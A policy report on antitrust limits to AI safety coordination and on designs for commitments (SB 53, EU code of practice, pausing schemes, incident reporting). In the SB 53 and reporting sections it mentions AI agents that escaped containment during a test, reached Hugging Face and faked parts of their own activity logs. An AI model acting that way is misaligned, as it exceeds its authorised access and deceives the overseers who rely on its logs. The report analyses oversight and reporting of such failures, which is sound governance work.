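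The weakest part of the case is probably the claim that the companies made an agreement. Companies can lawfully behave alike if each decides independently, and supporting an idea on social media is not a promise to train fewer models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses had different lengths and causes, and some came before the essay. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged pact.

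The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI's part of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not decide whether the slowdown was legal.

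The FTC could act even without proof of an agreement, because it can pursue a company for inviting a rival to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war. Amodei's essay was about safety rather than prices, but it was at least as public as that call.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

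The FTC and the Justice Department have left companies with less guidance on collaboration between competitors than they had two years ago. The agencies' guidelines, published in 2000 and since withdrawn, included "safety zones" where they would not normally intervene. One zone covered groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are probably too big for the market-share zone, but might have qualified for the research zone because of competition from Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. Neither zone protected an agreement that was illegal per se.

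The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article, reports that the Trump administration took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued one since.

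Enforcement officials have shown little interest in an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, was friendlier. On 17 September he said that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI, and that any frontier developer could have a meeting. None had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

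By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) described it as broad enough to permit a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had first mentioned a much narrower waiver for conversations.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than their public statements suggest. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety, which is very likely true of jailbreaks and test methods. Amodei asked for government support because some coordination that would affect the pace of AI development is "legally challenging", which is also very likely true. The companies therefore need no waiver for most of what they do now, but would need one, or a law, for the further coordination Amodei wants.

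Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, also thinks that legitimate safety work needs no exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He adds that companies do not have to coordinate to sell safe products. That is true when one company can fix a fault alone, but it does not address the case of a company that wants to wait but fears that its rivals will not. Most of the experts in the Chamber's survey opposed an exemption and wanted guidance instead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

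Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who has called the leading labs a "cartel", objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The legal term "cartel" fits an agreement on prices or output better than a plan to write tests, so SAFA is not a cartel merely because three rivals founded it. It could come close to being one if its members used the tests to keep companies like Cohere out of the market. A waiver would then remove one of the few legal remedies Cohere had.

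### Four ways to make an agreement legal

Competition lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver implies. The available routes differ in what they protect.

| Route | Sharing tests | Agreeing to slow down | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law on joint research | Protects it | Does not protect it | Plaintiffs can recover only actual losses |
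| Justice Department review letter | Likely to approve | Unlikely to approve | Still possible |
| New statutory safe harbour | Could protect it | Could protect it | Congress could block them |
| Government rule | Could require it | Could require a limit | Little basis for one if companies only obey |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, so a pact to slow one another's research would fall outside it.

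Since 2004 the act has also covered standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but this protection does not extend to the companies that take part. SAFA might qualify if it admitted smaller developers and gave them a real vote, but Google and its partners would still be liable for their own conduct.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department revived the practice in 2026. Reviews can be quick. During the pandemic, antitrust agencies aimed to answer within seven days, and the department cleared several drug companies to share information about making antibody treatments. A letter would suit SAFA's testing rules, but subscribers like the *Buist* plaintiffs could still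 sue, and the department could change its position.

Only Congress can create a safe harbour that binds the courts. In 1990 it gave television broadcasters a three-year antitrust exemption to agree on voluntary guidelines about violence, but the exemption did not cover boycotts. The three big networks published joint standards in 1992. A similar law could let AI developers discuss, for a limited time and with officials present, when to stop training. The television law is a precedent for a narrow exemption, though voluntary guidelines cost the networks much less than a slowdown would cost AI companies.

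Officials' approval does not exempt an agreement from competition law unless a statute provides for it. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their plan to buy up surplus petrol and raise prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. The White House accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

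A government rule avoids the antitrust problem best, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. A privately run body can get some of this protection if a federal agency supervises it closely. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit against investment banks because the Securities and Exchange Commission already regulated the conduct. SAFA, as planned, would have no federal agency supervising it.

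Deals that companies negotiate with a government are less protected from antitrust challenges. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California on stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which it closed the next year without taking action.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main rule on agreements between companies, expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development." An agreement only to slow AI development would therefore probably be illegal in the EU too, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. But the article allows agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place.

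In a decision published in 2000, the Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers with more than 90 percent of European sales agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It counted both lower pollution and customers' savings on electricity as benefits.

Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) describes current EU policy on environmental agreements as more permissive than American policy. Since 2023 the Commission's guidelines have let companies count benefits to society in defence of an agreement if the customers who pay for it largely overlap with the people who gain. A disaster would hurt AI subscribers too, so developers might have a better safety defence under EU law than under American law. Nobody has tested this defence on an AI agreement, and an American waiver would not protect developers in Europe.

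## Design options for voluntary and mandatory commitments

Competition law limits what AI developers can promise one another, but anyone drafting an agreement or a statute still has seven design choices to make. The table lists the main options for each, with one real example.

| Choice | Options | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rule covers | Companies that sign; every developer above a certain size; any model that fails a danger test | California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Cheaper training methods can put a dangerous model below the line |
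| What they owe | Shared knowledge; a procedure; a measured result; a limit on pace | SB 53 requires a published safety framework | A company can follow a weak procedure perfectly |
| Legal force | Public promise; contract; law | The White House accord is a promise | A company can drop it without penalty |
| What triggers the duty | A date; an amount of computing power; a test result; an incident; enough rivals joining | OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards once a model reaches "critical" capability | The company judges its own test |
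| Who checks | The company; an auditor it hires; an industry body; the government | Illinois requires outside audits of large developers | An auditor who needs the fee has a reason to be lenient |
| What a breach costs | Bad publicity; a fine; expulsion; loss of a market | FINRA can expel a broker | Expulsion means little if a company can sell without belonging |
| How the rule changes | New negotiations; a scheduled review; an agency's decision; a majority vote | Two-thirds of the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits | A body that can tighten a rule quickly can often loosen it quickly |

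These design choices depend on one another. A limit on pace, for example, also needs an inspector who can see every large training run and, in the United States, probably a statute. Drafters who want more than sharing safety technology but can't get such a limit can mostly only require procedures and equipment, because AI has no agreed unit of risk for setting a measurable target.

A rule can also reward compliance instead of punishing failure, as "no-lose" climate targets were meant to do. California took this approach to audits in September 2026. One new law requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, and another creates a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but hiring one may help a company defend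 itself in court over harm its AI causes. Days later, Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the laws in California and New York but also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains. Auditors and governments could also divide the work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal under which private auditors would run routine tests that need only an ordinary user's access, while officials with security clearances would examine a model's inner workings and test for critical risks. The officials' work would require far more staff than CAISI has now.

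### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act combines binding duties with a voluntary way of meeting them. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe have had to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The Act describes each duty in a sentence or so, without naming the tests to run or setting a deadline in days for reporting an incident.

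Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter must write a risk framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before release. In most cases, it must also have outsiders test the model. It must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including any in which a model copies its own weights to a computer outside the company's control.

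A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply, whereas a company that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Under a purely voluntary scheme, refusing would have left Meta with no obligations, but here it must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

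The European Commission could not fine anyone during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's first fines under another EU technology law, the Digital Markets Act, came 13 months after it opened the investigations, so a fine over an AI model before autumn 2027 would be quick by that standard.

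The code's main weakness is that each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable, as companies did under the Seoul commitments. Here the AI Office can object, but to succeed it would have to make a stronger case about a model than the company engineers who built it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) legally requires large AI developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. It took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. A developer that breaks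 its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

The company may rewrite the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to break a commitment can therefore remove it first. The law also gives company lawyers a reason to promise less, because the state could fine the company for breaking any specific commitment.

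Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the design on the grounds that companies hold most of the expertise. The law therefore lets them choose their safety practices, while allowing the government to check their claims and producing evidence for better laws later. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers compulsory disclosure the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 gives the public only "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for lacking systematic verification, which leaves the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers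 and its own suspicions.

#### The Hugging Face test

The first big incident supported the critics. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that OpenAI's escape "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law requires a report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but only for four kinds of "critical safety incident":

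- someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

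Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the first three criteria did not apply. The fourth came closer to applying than the official's answer suggests, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking skill, not deception. The state would still have needed to find that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is arguable.

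Under SB 53's first definition of a reportable incident, if a foreign government stole the weights of the most dangerous model in California, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody was injured. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that New York's 2025 bill had a broader trigger, which required companies to report incidents that gave evidence of increased risk.

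Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state has used older laws against OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in October. Attorney General Rob Bonta then sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

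California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants a court order and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. Judges may count differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the money. No court has ruled on either claim.

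Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require that models be monitored, during training and testing, for incidents that could compromise another company's data. SB 53's own review process would not address this problem because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass any change.

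CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among US states on published safety frameworks. With that consensus forming, other states may copy SB 53's gaps along with its strengths.

### Participation thresholds

A drafter can also have a duty take effect only once enough rivals have accepted it. The Kyoto and Montreal Protocols both had such a participation threshold. This suits a developer that would slow down if its competitors did, because it is not bound until enough others join.

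Suppose five developers consider a pact to limit the pace of training. It would take effect once companies with at least 80 percent of frontier computing power have signed. The shares below are invented.

| Developer | Share of computing power | Share that signs if only this developer refuses | Does the pact take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | No |
| B | 25% | 75% | No |
| C | 20% | 80% | Yes |
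| D | 15% | 85% | Yes |
| E | 10% | 90% | Yes |

Any developer with more than 20 percent has a veto, so A can block the pact even if all its rivals sign. It might oppose any common limit, or demand a looser one in return for joining, much as Russia gained bargaining power over the Kyoto Protocol. Two small developers, D and E, can also block the pact together, because only 75 percent remains if both refuse.

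The threshold also helps keep members in. Suppose every developer but E has signed, bringing the signatories' share to 90 percent. If D then left, the share would fall to 75 percent and the limit would lapse for everyone. D therefore has a good reason to stay, provided it prefers a slower industry to a race. E has no such reason to join, because the pact works without it and it can free-ride on the others' restraint.

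Lowering the threshold to 70 percent would remove A's veto, but the other four developers could then be holding back while A, the largest, carried on. Raising it to 95 percent would give even E a veto. Two thresholds would probably work better. Members might have to share incident reports and run common tests once signatories reached 60 percent, and accept a limit on pace only at 80 percent. If A refused to sign, the reporting and testing requirements could still take effect without the limit on pace.

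The members' share of computing power can also change after signing. If C stayed out and doubled its own, their share would fall from 80 percent to 67. C could end a pact that lapsed automatically below 80 percent by buying more chips, while a pact that never lapsed would bind its members however far C pulled ahead. The drafter could let members vote to relax the limit after a notice period, during which C might still join.

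Somebody would have to measure each developer's share of computing power, which companies treat as a commercial secret. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to which developers matter, because one with a 5 percent share could release a dangerous open-weight model distilled from a rival's.

In September 2026 three state legislators, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, with outsiders verifying compliance (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). A participation threshold would fit such a pact well, but it would not make it legal, because the companies would still be rivals agreeing to slow down, even if the agreement took effect only once enough of them had signed.

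### Coordinated pausing

Other commitments depend on what developers find in their models. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which one developer's discovery stops several of them:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
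4. Researchers study the capability, and the companies put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the companies meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get AI developers to pause, from voluntary to legally required. In the first, each company decides whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to. In the second, developers agree with one another in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, and each promises to pause if any company's model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

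The pauses of 2026 resemble the first version without its third step. OpenAI's worries about Astra in August, for example, did not oblige Google or Anthropic to stop anything. The second version would add that step, but it is also the most likely to break competition law, which Alaga and Schuett saw as a major obstacle.

A shared auditor would make the third version easier to defend, because the companies would not need to show one another their models or plans. But they would still have agreed with one another to stop work, and a mistake by the auditor could halt the whole industry. The fourth version avoids most of the antitrust problem, but a national law would still allow leakage.

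All four versions give a developer's managers reason to prefer easy tests, because finding a dangerous capability stops the developer's own work and, in the last three versions, probably its rivals' work too. The third version handles this problem best, since the auditor chooses the tests and loses nothing when a model fails them.

### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues apply a similar idea to governments. Their proposed treaty would require developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty makes a pause conditional on danger, unlike a pact that is conditional on rivals joining. A government that expects its developers'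 models to pass the audits gives up little by signing.

There is no agreement on where to set the threshold. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range that falls entirely below SB 53's threshold. Most proposals call for revising the number as training methods improve. One would have governments meet at least once a year to do this, while other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. Reviews every couple of months would better match the pace of the technology but would be very hard for a treaty body to sustain.

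A bigger difficulty is that the power to pause depends on tests that can't show a model is safe. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet serve as certification. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably no help in making a weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. He favors tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

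Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Under their rule, an uncertain result would stop training, whereas training could continue if the institutes had to prove danger.

Access would also be a problem, because an institute may be able to examine the inside of a model only if the developer is in its own country. The treaty would therefore need each government to trust the others' findings. The United States and China, for example, would have to rely on each other's findings about the models they worry about most.

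### One duty at four strengths

A commitment could require developers to report a containment failure within 72 hours. A containment failure is when a model or agent reaches a computer, network or account that its developer did not authorise it to use. This definition covers the Hugging Face attack because it applies even if no one is injured and includes failures during tests.

The reporting clock starts when an employee or a monitoring system first flags evidence of the failure. SB 53's clock starts when the company discovers a critical incident, which gives a company more time if it investigates slowly. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May 2026, as Mission Local reported, but it did not disclose the attack until July. If the clock had started at the first flag, a report might have been due weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

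| Strength | Wording |
|---|---|
| Shared practice | Members aim to tell one another about any containment failure within 72 hours. |
| Public pledge | We will publish a notice of any containment failure within 72 hours. |
| Membership rule | Each member shall report any containment failure to the standards body within 72 hours and give its investigators the relevant logs. A member that reports late shall pay $5 million a day. |
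| Statute | Every frontier developer shall report any containment failure to the regulator within 72 hours. The regulator may inspect the developer's logs and systems. A developer that fails to report is liable for up to 1 percent of its yearly revenue. |

**Shared practice** gets technical details to the engineers who can use them. A rival that learns which flaw let an agent escape its test environment can check its own the same day. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute reports receive them. The scheme covers near misses, and only governments receive details of how companies build their models. Reciprocity gives companies a reason to join, but it doesn't reveal when a company reports small failures and hides a large one.

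**The public pledge** lets customers, journalists and officials learn of a failure. A company that hides one may face a claim that it deceived the public, as California already alleges about OpenAI's safety statements. But attackers can read the notice too, so a sensible company won't describe the flaw until it has fixed it, and rivals may therefore learn less than they would from a private exchange. The company can also withdraw the pledge whenever it likes.

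**The membership rule** adds an inspector and a financial penalty, but only for developers that join. A member that reported 30 days late would owe $150 million under its contract. The membership body could keep the company's name confidential while sharing the technical lesson with other members. To stop a company from resigning as soon as an agent escapes, the contract should require a year's notice and keep the member liable for earlier failures.

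**The statute** also covers that developer, and no developer can withdraw from it. A company with $50 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $500 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The regulator could also inspect a company that had reported nothing, which matters because a company with poor monitoring will find few failures to report. The statute therefore needs a second duty, to monitor models during training and testing, much as OpenAI has asked California to require. It should also exempt what developers tell one another, or their lawyers will end the shared practice.

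A legislature that writes a 72-hour deadline into a statute has to pass another law to change it. The EU put its deadlines in a code of practice, so the AI Office can have them revised without amending the AI Act, but a company that hasn't signed the code can argue for a different deadline.
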